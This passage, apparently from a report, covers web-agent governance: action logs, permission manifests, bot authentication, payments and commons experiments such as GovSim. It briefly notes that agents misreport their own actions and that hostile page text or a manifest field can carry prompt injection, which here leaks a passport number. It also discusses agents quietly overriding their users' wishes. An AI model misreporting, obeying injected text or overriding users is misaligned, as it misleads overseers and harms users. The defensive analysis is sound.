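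The log also has to be accurate. Agents sometimes misreport their own actions, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw record. Confirmation from the other party is better still for actions outside the agent's own software. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted proof that an agent had cancelled subscriptions as asked, and an email from the company would be enough.

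Undo goes further, but it works only for actions that can still be reversed. An agent can empty a basket, restore a file from a backup or cancel a hotel room that has free cancellation, but it can't take back a passport number it gave to the wrong site. Providers can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for instance by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it. The delay helps only users who check the log before it ends. Four people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to be able to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

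### A flight to Lisbon with four limits

Suppose a user in Manchester asks an agent to book her a return flight to Lisbon. She sets a maximum of £220 including fees, and wants to fly out on 9 or 10 April and back on 12 April. The agent must ask her before it pays, and its permission to book expires on Sunday at midnight. A payment card issued for this task enforces the maximum, and a separate program checks the dates.

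| What goes wrong | Do the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| The only seats left cost £260 | Yes, the card declines the payment |
| The agent selects 9 May | Yes, if the program reads the airline's booking page and not the agent's summary |
| She books a flight herself, and the agent finds another a week later | Yes, the permission has expired |
| She books a flight herself, and the agent finds another the next day | Only if she refuses when it asks |
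| A pre-ticked box adds £25 of insurance to a £180 fare | Only if the request lists the insurance and she reads it |
| The agent picks a £210 flight with a seven-hour stopover, though a direct one costs £150 | Only if she sees the alternative or thinks to look for it |
| Hostile text on a page gets the agent to reveal her passport number | No, none of the limits covers information |
| The fare rises above £220 while the agent waits for her answer | No, and the confirmation caused the delay |

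The stopover is the hardest of these to prevent. The £210 flight meets every condition she set, yet it wastes £60 and most of a day. A maximum of £160 would have ruled it out. But if the direct flight then sold out, the agent would book nothing, even though she would have paid £200 for another good one. Her limits rule out the flights she won't accept, but the agent can't use them to work out which of the remaining flights she would prefer.

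She could add that she wants a direct flight if there is one, and ask to see the best three options before the agent pays. That would probably avoid the stopover, but she would have to compare flights, which is part of what she wanted the agent to do.

### What each check costs

Every added check gives the user some control back, together with some of the work they were trying to avoid. Some invented figures show when this is worth it. Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases are wrong, the user catches half of the errors when asked, and an uncaught error costs the full price. A confirmation then saves, on average,

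0.02 × 0.5 × price

For a £200 flight, that saving is £2. If the user values her time at £12 an hour, a minute spent reading the request costs her 20p, so she should read it. For a £3 jar of miso, the saving is 3p, which is about what ten seconds of her time is worth. Asking her to confirm that an item should go in the basket saves almost nothing, because she can remove it before paying.

Small checks can also make large ones less effective. If 20 minor requests tire her so much that she catches only a fifth of the errors at the payment step, the confirmation for the flight is worth 80p instead of £2. The minor requests have then taken up her time and reduced her protection by £1.20.

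The experiments suggest that this burden is real. In He and colleagues' study, people who could edit the plan reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration than those who couldn't, and they were less confident in the plan. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Users may also have little time to spare for checks. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents would typically pay $3 a month to automate a travel task, which at $15 an hour equals 12 minutes of their time a month.

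Counting only money and time leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. Someone who enjoys planning trips doesn't mind comparing three options, and loses something when an agent chooses for them, even if it books the perfect flight. A user whose hands shake finds every extra tap harder than most people do. A provider that required the same number of checks from everyone would serve one of these two users badly.

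## Site rules, identification and payment that agents can follow automatically

Websites, like users, set limits on what agents may do, but they have few ways to state those limits in a form that software can follow. A site's operator can block agents, require a CAPTCHA or publish terms of use that hardly anyone reads. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many operators block all automated access because they have no simple way to allow some actions and forbid others.

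The proposed permission manifest, agent-permissions.json, is a file in which a site sets out what agents may do on its pages. A site can't use the file to identify who sent an agent, check whether a user authorised it, or take payment, so other designs are meant to cover those needs.

### What the manifest contains

The file sits at a fixed place on the site, `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`, where any agent can look for it. A page can link to a different file, whose rules replace the site-wide ones on that page. JSON is a common text format for structured data, so most software can already read it.

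The file has four fields:

- `metadata` gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the file's author.
- `resource_rules` covers elements of a page, such as buttons, links and forms.
- `action_guidelines` holds rules in ordinary language for behaviour that no single button represents.
- `api` lists official interfaces that agents can use instead of the pages.

Only `metadata` and `resource_rules` are mandatory. Each rule for page elements specifies whether agents may perform a particular action on them. It can also set conditions, such as a maximum rate, certain hours of the day or confirmation by a person. The operator identifies the elements with CSS selectors, which web designers already use to choose which parts of a page to style. Marro and colleagues give three examples.

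| Action | Elements | Allowed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Anything labelled "no-agent" | No | None |
| Click | The "Post" button | Yes | At most 10 times in an hour |
| Follow a link | Every link | Yes | A person must confirm first |

The written guidelines use MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT, which have fixed meanings in internet standards. In one example, an agent that creates an account MUST add "_bot" to its username. In another, an agent MUST NOT send direct messages to users, though it may write to the site's administrators.

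Operators can express almost none of this in robots.txt, which covers only the addresses programs may fetch and, for some programs, a minimum delay between requests. An airline can't use it to let agents check which seats are free but require a person's approval before they pay for one. A newer format, llms.txt, guides language models to a site's main content. Another, AIPref, is a standard still in development for stating how AI companies may use that content, but neither format governs what an agent may click.

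### Giving away twelve pieces of furniture

Suppose a user asks an agent to advertise 12 pieces of furniture on a neighbourhood noticeboard whose manifest contains the rules above. The agent's software reads the manifest first. It adds the written guidelines to the model's input, so the agent should open an account under a name like "carol_bot". It passes the rules for page elements to the part of the software that controls the browser.

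Each time the model generates an instruction to click "Post", the software checks the rule and lets the browser click if the agent has clicks left. Ten adverts go up this way. The software blocks the eleventh click before it reaches the page, so the last two adverts have to wait until the hour is up. This works even if the model ignores the limit, because an ordinary program counts the clicks.

The noticeboard also links to its advice on collecting heavy items, but the user has to agree before the agent can follow the link. In the example from Marro and colleagues, that condition applies to every link on the page, so an errand involving 30 links would produce 30 requests and probably considerable approval fatigue. A sensible operator would require confirmation only for links that commit the user to something.

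The username guideline is less dependable because it works only if the model follows a written instruction. A hostile site could also use this field for prompt injection. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text and limit its influence over important actions.

The rules for page elements can fail for more mundane reasons. If pressing Enter also publishes an advert, a rule about clicking "Post" won't cover it, so the operator needs another rule about submitting the form. A redesign might rename the button, and then the old rule would no longer match anything.

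Marro and colleagues built a tool that crawls a site and writes the manifest from the operator's plain-language instructions. The operator could rerun it after each redesign. They also built a Python library that checks an agent's actions against the manifest. They present these prototypes as evidence that the design is practical, but they report no measurements of how often agents comply or whether sites that publish a manifest block fewer agents.

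### Why agents would comply, and when they shouldn't

An agent can ignore the manifest. Marro and colleagues accept this weakness because robots.txt has it too and has still been useful. Search engines generally respected robots.txt because both they and the sites benefited, but many scrapers ignored it because they wanted as much data as possible. Marro and colleagues argue that agent providers would comply with the manifest because sites would then have less reason to block them. Once the most popular agent software checks the manifest by default, ignoring it would also take deliberate effort.

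The prospect of fewer blocks gives providers a reason to comply only if sites can tell which agents follow the rules. The noticeboard's operators can count how often each account posts, but they can't check whether a user really confirmed a link. They also have no record of an agent that is visiting for the first time. Marro and colleagues leave enforcement out of the format, partly so that small sites can use it, so operators need another way to recognise agents that have behaved well before.

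Operators can also write rules that protect only their own sales. For example, a shop could declare that agents MUST NOT compare its prices with anyone else's. This rule would not address fraud or server load, and an agent that obeyed it would be working for the shop against its own user. Pattison and colleagues warn that platforms may present such rules as security measures.

The manifest has no separate field for the reason behind a rule. Adding one would make weak reasons easier to spot, although a shop could still invent a convincing reason. Providers will have to decide which rules their agents follow, and an agent should at least tell its user when a rule has stopped it from doing something. A user who knows the agent skipped the price comparison can compare prices herself or shop elsewhere.

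Marro and colleagues think the manifest suits shops, government portals and booking pages, which benefit when agents complete tasks. They think it is less suitable for sites funded by advertising, which can lose income even when agents follow every rule.

### How a site checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, would make it much harder for one program to pose as another. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) describe how it works in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

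1. The provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a few details. These include the name of the site, the address of the published key, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks that the signature matches.
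4. If it matches, the site can recognise the address and apply whatever policy it likes. It might admit the agent, limit its requests or turn it away.

The provider and the site don't need any earlier agreement. A company that filters traffic for the site can also do the checking.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds the provider's private key signed those details. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one. A missing signature is even less informative. Meunier and Major point out that their August version gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, because most requests are unsigned and may well come from people.

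The minimum signature also covers the site but not the page or the contents of a form, so somebody who intercepts it can attach it to another request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. For example, somebody could reuse the signature from an order for one jar of miso to order fifty. Providers can also sign the page's address and a digital fingerprint of the contents, which seems worth the extra computing for agents that spend money.

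Agents that run on the user's own computer, as Comet does, are harder to fit into this scheme. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone could extract it and pose as the agent. The provider could sign requests on its own servers instead, but that would slow browsing and let the provider see which sites its users visit. If a key leaks, the provider cannot revoke it immediately under the draft. It can only remove the matching public key from its list and wait for sites to update their copies.

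The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, set April 2026 as the target for submitting finished specifications for approval. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's history of the document (2026). The format may still change, although some agents and sites were already using earlier versions by then.

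### Linking an agent to its user

The IETF group has ruled out authenticating the people behind agents. A shop that checks a signature may learn that a request comes from a particular company's agent, but not whether a customer sent it. A delegation token, which is a digital record of what a user has allowed an agent to do, can link the request to a customer.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) bases its token on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one app limited access to an account held with another company. For example, a newspaper subscriber logs in as usual and creates a token for her agent. The token records her subscription, the agent that may use it, the permitted purposes and an expiry date. The agent sends the token with each request, and the newspaper checks it before providing the article. She can cancel the token without changing her password.

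Pattison and colleagues cite a related proposal by South and colleagues (2025) to extend OAuth 2.0 and a companion login standard, OpenID Connect, to create auditable links between agents and users. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues to give AI systems their own IDs. A site can use such an ID to identify the system it is dealing with, and a delegation token to check what that system's user has allowed.

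Tokens could solve much of the problem with shared passwords. The nurse who orders groceries every Friday could let her agent fill a basket and pay up to £80, but not read her old orders or change her address. The supermarket has to offer permissions that narrow, though. If it offers only "full access to your account", the token's main advantage over a password is that it's easier to cancel. A supermarket that doesn't want agents can decline to issue tokens.

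### Proving authorisation without naming the user

Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle would let an agent withhold its user's name wherever a person could visit anonymously, such as on a page about an illness.

With Web Bot Auth, users of a large provider get some privacy because thousands of people's requests carry the same address. In their August version, Meunier and Major also forbid tying a signing key to a particular person. But someone who runs an agent from their own domain isn't hidden among other users, because every site the agent visits receives an address that only one person uses. Meunier and Major say that agents meant to stay unidentified should use a different protocol.

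*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes one way to authenticate agents. An agent first registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the agent meets a published policy, which might require that a registered company runs it, and gives it a signed endorsement.

When the agent first visits a site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows it holds a valid endorsement without showing which one. The proof includes a code that stays the same if the agent uses the endorsement twice at that site within a set period, so the agent can't pose as several new visitors. The code is different at another site, so the two sites can't use it to match their records. The site then issues a credential valid for a limited number of requests. The agent uses this credential on later visits, and the site can't use it to link those visits.

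The site's operator therefore learns that an approved agent is visiting and is within its limit. The operator might still recognise the agent by other means, such as its network address.

This hides the agent and the company that runs it, but it doesn't prove that a user sent the agent. An anchor could come close to what Pattison and colleagues want by issuing endorsements only after a user had approved a task, but Rescorla and Barnes don't propose this. In February, Pauly (2026) asked another IETF group whether to adopt a way of distributing keys that would support both pseudonyms and delegation.

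Anonymity makes misbehaviour harder to deal with. A site can cut off an anonymous agent that exceeds its limit, but can't ban it permanently or audit what it has done over time. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this when they go through the needs listed in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), which was written to inform the IETF group.

Cheap registration would also weaken the limits. One of Rescorla and Barnes's example policies is a $100 registration fee. If the noticeboard allowed each endorsed agent 10 posts an hour, someone who wanted 500 an hour would need 50 registrations, costing $5,000. That would deter many spammers but not a company with a large marketing budget, and even $100 is a lot for a student who wants to run one agent. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as a work in progress that has not yet had significant security analysis.

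### Paying for a page

When a browser requests a page that doesn't exist, the site responds with the code 404. The web's designers reserved another code, 402, for "Payment Required" in 1992, but sites hardly used it and relied on advertising and subscriptions instead. Marro and colleagues describe how Cloudflare revived the idea for crawlers in its Pay per Crawl system.

A crawler requests a page, and the site replies that payment is required. The crawler identifies itself and agrees to the price. A broker then handles the payment, and the site delivers the page. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, has a related system, x402, that can handle payments when agents use official interfaces.

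In the earlier invented example, a cooking site needed about $0.0006 per request to make up for a lost human visit. An agent that made 60 requests at each of five such sites would owe

60 × 5 × $0.0006 = $0.18

Most users wouldn't mind paying 18 cents for a good answer. But processing a card payment of $0.0006 would cost far more than the payment itself, so a broker would probably have to combine many small charges into one payment. The broker would then also have a detailed record of what each agent had read.

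Pattison and colleagues expect small payments to work better with agents than they did with people, because an agent can judge whether a page is worth the fee and spare its user the effort. The agent has to decide before reading the page, though. A site could also spread one recipe over 20 pages and charge for each, so the agent would need a spending limit per site as well as one for the whole task.

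Bandara and colleagues propose that sites charge agents by the token, meaning the small piece of text that language models process and AI companies bill for, not a delegation token. An agent that looked up one fact would pay less than one that read a whole archive. The drawback is that sites would earn more from longer pages. For example, a recipe that followed 2,000 words about the author's holiday would earn more than the same recipe on its own.

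Their broader principle is that an agent should owe a site whatever its user would owe. This works well for a newspaper subscriber, whose agent would get in on her existing subscription, but badly for the cooking site, which is free to people but shows them advertisements. An agent that also paid nothing would leave the site with the same loss it has now. Bandara and colleagues suggest that pages could include advertisements for agents to pass on to their users, but concede that agent providers would have little incentive to show them.

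### Using an official interface instead of the page

A site or program can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, to offer functions that an agent can call directly. The noticeboard might offer a "create advert" function, with fields for a title, a description and a photograph. The agent fills these in and sends them without having to find the "Post" button.

Using an official interface is usually better for both sides, because the site doesn't have to send a full page with images for each advert and the agent keeps working after a redesign. Marro and colleagues recommend that agents use these interfaces wherever they exist, which is why the manifest has a field for them. WebMCP, a newer proposal, would let web pages themselves offer functions of this kind to agents.

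However, the site decides which functions to offer. An airline could let agents search for flights and pay for them but leave out cancellation. Under the manifest, an agent can use the ordinary page for anything the interface lacks. Users would lose that option if the airline admitted agents only through the interface.

Members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, discussed some of these risks at a session. *Open web vs AI*, a hidde.blog post by the session's organiser, reports that some participants wanted work on WebMCP to take threats to the open web into account. They also suggested standards for payment and for crediting sources. Others doubted that the web needed saving, and several pointed out that many people want agents to help them browse. The post mentions no decision to pursue any of the suggestions.

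### Asking agents to declare their purpose

The manifest lists a site's rules, and the agent follows them without having to explain itself. Bandara and colleagues propose an "agent-first web" in which agents would disclose more about their visits. Each request would include the system the agent runs on, the agent's usage tier, whether its user is anonymous or a subscriber, and the purpose of the visit, such as personal use, search or training.

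A site would publish its terms in a file called agents.txt. For example, the terms could let a personal agent read 100,000 tokens a day without logging in, let a subscriber's agent read without limit, and require a training crawler to have a licence. Sites would limit how much agents read but block only those that behaved maliciously.

Bandara and colleagues consider an agent's purpose more important than its identity, and argue that agents shouldn't have to prove fully who they are. In their design, an agent would still identify itself by signing the name of its system, and sites would check the signature against a registry of known operators.

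The agents.txt proposal claims that, unlike robots.txt, agents.txt is "not an honor system", because a server can apply the right terms automatically. But the server has to rely on the purpose that the agent declares, and a training crawler could declare personal use. A signature would identify who made the declaration, which could help a site that later found it was false, but it wouldn't verify the purpose. The example file includes a category for malicious bots, but a malicious bot has no reason to declare itself as one. Agents and sites would also need to agree on a common list of purposes, which the IETF group has excluded from its work.

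The noticeboard could use agents.txt to limit how much an agent reads and the manifest to limit how often it posts. The manifest is better at preventing a specific mistake, such as paying without confirmation, because the agent's own software can check each action. Declared purposes are more useful for setting a price or a reading limit, if most agents declare them honestly.

Declarations can also expose users without naming them. In Bandara and colleagues' example, the agent declares its exact model. Weaker models tend to get worse deals, so a seller who knew a customer was using one could hold out for a higher price. Declaring only the model's provider would reveal less.

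### Who would control the checks

Cloudflare already sets the default rules for agents on many sites. It could end up checking their signatures and handling their payments too.

Under Web Bot Auth, any provider can publish a public key without asking permission, and any site can look it up. But small sites will probably leave the checking to whichever company already filters their traffic. If that company admits only agents it knows, it could turn away a new provider's agents even when their signatures are valid. This would be particularly hard on the independent "agent advocates" that Kapoor and colleagues hope for, which might need approval from a few network companies before they were of much use.

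Anonymous credentials would give similar power to the anchors, which Rescorla and Barnes compare to the fairly small number of organisations that issue certificates for secure websites. Having few anchors is convenient because an agent then needs few registrations. But a large network could run its own anchor, and an agent it turned away might lose access to every site that accepted only that anchor. Several independent anchors with published policies would reduce that risk. The registry that Bandara and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because existing agent operators would maintain it and might not welcome competitors.

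The IETF group's charter requires it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the openness of the web. Even if a technical standard keeps the signature check open to everyone, filtering companies can still refuse agents they don't recognise. Site owners would have more control if they could see which agents these companies had refused and overrule those decisions. New providers would also need a way to appeal, since site owners are unlikely to overrule a refusal for an agent they have never heard of.

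## Getting agents to restrain themselves when they share a limited resource

A permission manifest can limit how often an agent posts or searches. Many of the resources agents use have no such limit, so an agent can do exactly what its user wants while helping to ruin one that every user needs. Economists often use a fishery to explain this problem.

### Five agents and one lake

A lake holds 100 tons of fish, and five agents fish there, each for a different user. At the end of every month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

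If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100 and refill the lake every month, so each agent has 120 tons after twelve months. If each takes 15 tons in the first month, only 25 tons remain, and these double to 50. If each then takes 10, the lake is empty and every agent finishes with 25 tons.

All five users would prefer 120 tons, but each agent has a reason to take a little extra. Suppose one takes 15 tons in the first month while the others take 10. That leaves 45 tons, which grow to 90. To refill the lake, all five take 8 tons in the second month, then 10 in each month after that. Over the year the greedy agent collects 123 tons and the others collect 118 each, so its user gains 3 tons and the other four lose 8 between them.

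An agent that holds back alone can leave its user worse off. If it takes 10 tons while the other four take 15 each, the remaining 30 tons grow to 60. Suppose the five agents then empty the lake and split the catch equally. The careful agent's user ends up with 22 tons and the others with 27 each. If her agent had also taken 15 tons at first, the lake would still have ended up empty, but she would have had 25 tons.

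Volunteer reviewers' time is fairly similar to the fish in the lake, because overuse can reduce the future supply. Reviewers who face too long a queue may give up, leaving fewer the next year. Trust is more fragile than a fish stock, because a site that has caught agents lying about who they are may distrust them for years, even if they behave well afterwards.

The comparison works less well for servers. An overloaded server usually regains its full capacity once traffic drops, and its operator can buy more, though the agents' users don't pay for it. The comparison also works less well for appointment slots, because a dentist has the same number next week however many agents compete for them. But an agent can still waste slots by holding four and cancelling three at the last minute. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a similar case, in which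 an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can go wrong. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together, as when two agents working for one household both order milk. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. The empty lake is an example of conflict, even though nobody was hostile. *Collusion* is cooperation that harms somebody else, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high together. So restraint that helps shoppers when agents share a booking system can hurt them when shops' agents avoid undercutting each other.

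### GovSim, the first test with language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned the fishery into a test called GovSim. Five agents running on the same language model shared a lake for up to twelve months. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then discussed it. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it never recovered. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic.

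Most models failed in every run. Several emptied the resource in the first month, leaving each agent with an average of 20 units. GPT-4o did best, making the resource last all twelve months in eight of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six.

Discussion helped agents restrain themselves. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. The agents had mostly used their conversations to agree on limits. Web agents whose users don't know each other usually don't have such conversations, so the results without discussion probably fit them better.

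The researchers also tested a reminder based on the moral question "What if everybody did that?" It told each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. With the reminder, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the reminder also gave the models the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to work out. When asked to choose a catch on their own, models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The improvement may therefore be due as much to being given that amount as to moral reasoning.

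In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are now old. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also points out that GovSim gave every agent the same role and the same right to fish. On the web, though, one agent may work for a single shopper and another for a company with thousands of accounts.

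### Newer models and larger groups

More capable models make fewer mistakes when estimating how much can be taken from a lake without depleting it, but they don't necessarily limit themselves to that amount. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites research in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

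Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, consider a case close to that of web agents, in which many assistants, each with its own user, send requests to the same online service. If too many are greedy, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants don't know each other and can't negotiate. They act too quickly for users to approve each request, but users can give a general instruction.

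The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three simple games. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that favoured the group. The models then turned their strategies into short programs, which let the researchers test groups of up to 256.

In the final experiment, 512 simulated users each chose a model and one of the two attitudes. They could see each other's results and tended to copy those who did better. The table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

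| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users favouring the group, groups of 4 | Users favouring the group, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The shared fund shows why size matters. Each agent either keeps one unit or pays it into the fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all *n* members. An agent that pays in gets back 2/*n*, so paying in costs its user

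1 − 2/*n* units

That is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. The group as a whole gains one unit in both cases, but in the large group almost all of the benefit goes to other members. Methods that sustain cooperation between two players, such as reputation and reciprocity, are also harder to use in large groups.

The experiment does not predict what real users will do. Its users cared only about results and could switch assistants freely, whereas many people stay with the one they have. The agents had only two options in each round and could not communicate. Willis and colleagues also found that the results depended on how strongly users favoured successful setups when choosing which to copy, though larger groups remained riskier. A real shopper would rarely know that a neighbour's agent had got a better deal by sending more requests. The pressure to copy might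 come instead from reviews that rank agents by the prices they find.

### When similar agents make the same choice

Agents can also get in each other's way without being greedy. Suppose a clinic releases 50 appointments at 8 am, and 50 users with no preference about the time send agents that run on the same model. If every agent asks for the earliest free slot, one gets it and 49 have to try again. Filling all 50 slots this way takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 requests. If each agent instead tried a random slot first, about 32 would get an appointment on the first attempt.

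Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a limited resource. With three agents and one place, each could simply ask with a probability of one third. Two or more would then ask at the same time in

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27

of rounds, or about 26%. With four agents and two places, the equivalent figure is about 31%. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson explain that agents that reason alike from the same history tend to act together, so some unpredictability makes the system safer. The comparison between large and small models was not fully controlled, and several of the models were old. Random choice has its own cost, too. With three agents and one place, nobody asks in about 30% of rounds.

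*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini chose between two identical roads every simulated day. A road used by *n* agents took 20 + 80 × *n*/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. The researchers varied the daily message to the agents.

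| Daily message to the agents | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so they crowded the other road instead. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road because each expected the other to be crowded. With 47 agents on the busy road, any one of them could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups broke this pattern in 100 rounds. Unlike a greedy agent at the lake, which gains something for its user, the agents on the busy road were failing their own users.

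In groups of 20 people who received the same warning, journeys averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the warning and others usually went against it, which may have kept traffic balanced between the roads. In mixed groups of five people and 15 agents, the people learned to take the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If something similar happened with appointments, people who booked for themselves would benefit, and those who delegated the task would lose out because their agents behaved alike.

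The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason before choosing reduced the crowding, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues also told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing. They did not test groups that mixed models.

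Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents also used too little of a resource when they had shared evidence that its capacity had grown. By contrast, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes trading experiments in which agents told to maximise profit followed the crowd in only a minority of the cases where doing so would have been profitable.

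Similarity can also help agents that need to follow the same convention, though not those that need to spread out. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.

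Some philosophers think that similar agents could cooperate by reasoning from their similarity. An agent at the lake might reason that four copies of the same model will probably make the same choice, so the real options are 10 tons for everyone or 15 for everyone, and it should take 10. Critics can reply that its choice doesn't cause the others' choices, and that if the others are going to hold back anyway, its user gains from a larger catch. The argument is also weaker when the other agents run on different models, as many on the web will.

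### What an agent owes its user

An agent that holds back may give away something that belongs to its user. If a patient with toothache asks for the earliest appointment, and her agent leaves it for somebody else without asking or telling her, it has overridden her decision. She might have agreed to wait if she had only wanted a check-up.

Not all restraint involves a sacrifice like this. When a user doesn't mind which appointment she gets, her agent can choose one at random, which reduces the load on the clinic's server without making her worse off. She also loses nothing if the agent gives up a restaurant table she will never use. Checking three supermarkets for miso instead of twelve may cost her a few pence, which she might gladly accept if she knew what the extra requests cost the shops. The hard cases arise when the user wants the resource and somebody else will take it if she doesn't.

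Kapoor and colleagues compare their "agent advocate" to a lawyer, but lawyers have to follow the court's rules, even when breaking them would help the client. Clients can accept this partly because the other side's lawyer has to follow the same rules. An agent that holds back while its rivals don't is more like a lawyer who keeps to a time limit that the other side ignores.

### Letting the user set the limit

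Users could decide how much restraint their agents should show. A user might tell an agent to visit no more than three shops, or to hold only one appointment at a time. This respects the user's autonomy most directly, because she chooses any sacrifice she makes.

However, she can't see how many other agents are visiting the same shops, so she has little basis for choosing a limit. If few people set limits, those who do will lose out and protect little. The careful agent's user at the lake lost 3 tons this way, and in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users in large groups mostly abandoned the considerate setting.

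Models can also differ in how they act on a vague instruction to be considerate. In the shared-fund game, strategies that Claude wrote to favour the group cooperated in about 68% of the situations tested, compared with 39% for Gemini's. A specific number, such as three shops, leaves less room for interpretation.

### Building restraint into the agent

A provider can see far more of the total use than any user can. It can limit how many requests its agents send to one site, and spread them over the day or across equivalent slots. If all five agents at the lake came from one provider, it could set the catch at 10 tons. Random choices and delays of a few seconds seem especially suitable as defaults, because they relieve crowding and most users would lose nothing they care about.

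The more a default disadvantages users, the harder it is to justify. The provider is deciding for its customers how generous they should be, and they may never find out. It may also want restraint for its own reasons, since an agent that visits fewer shops is cheaper to run. Users should at least know when their agent has stopped early to protect a resource, and be able to override that choice when their need is urgent. But an override that is too easy to use would defeat the purpose, because most people can think of a reason why their own errand is urgent.

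Competition makes restraint harder, because a provider whose agents hold back may lose customers to one whose agents don't. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will do much good when independent, self-interested companies develop the agents. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether considerate defaults would prevent the slide towards selfishness, but have not done so themselves.

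### A rule that binds every agent

If everyone at the lake has to stop at 10 tons, an agent can take its full share for its user without harming anybody, so it no longer has to choose between loyalty and restraint. The rule takes away each user's freedom to take more, but it protects their chance to keep fishing next month, which none of them could protect alone.

*Kant-Q* (2026) shows how well a common policy can work under ideal conditions. The method is a learning algorithm, not a language model, and it finds one action for all agents to take. In the GovSim fishery, every agent caught 120 tons over the year, whether there were five agents or 200, though the lake grew with the number of agents. But the method assumes that everyone follows the same policy, and most of the problem is getting people and companies to do so.

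Garrett Hardin argued in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" that people will exhaust any resource they share. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) contrasts this with Elinor Ostrom's later work on real communities that have managed shared resources successfully. Those communities needed ways to keep outsiders from taking whatever they liked and to govern themselves. On the web, a site can restrict access, but the users whose agents depend on it rarely have a say in its rules.

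Agents can write rules too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models in a modified GovSim fishery. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. In some runs, the agents could propose laws, such as catch limits or fines, by writing them as short programs, and then vote on them. The software enforced whatever passed.

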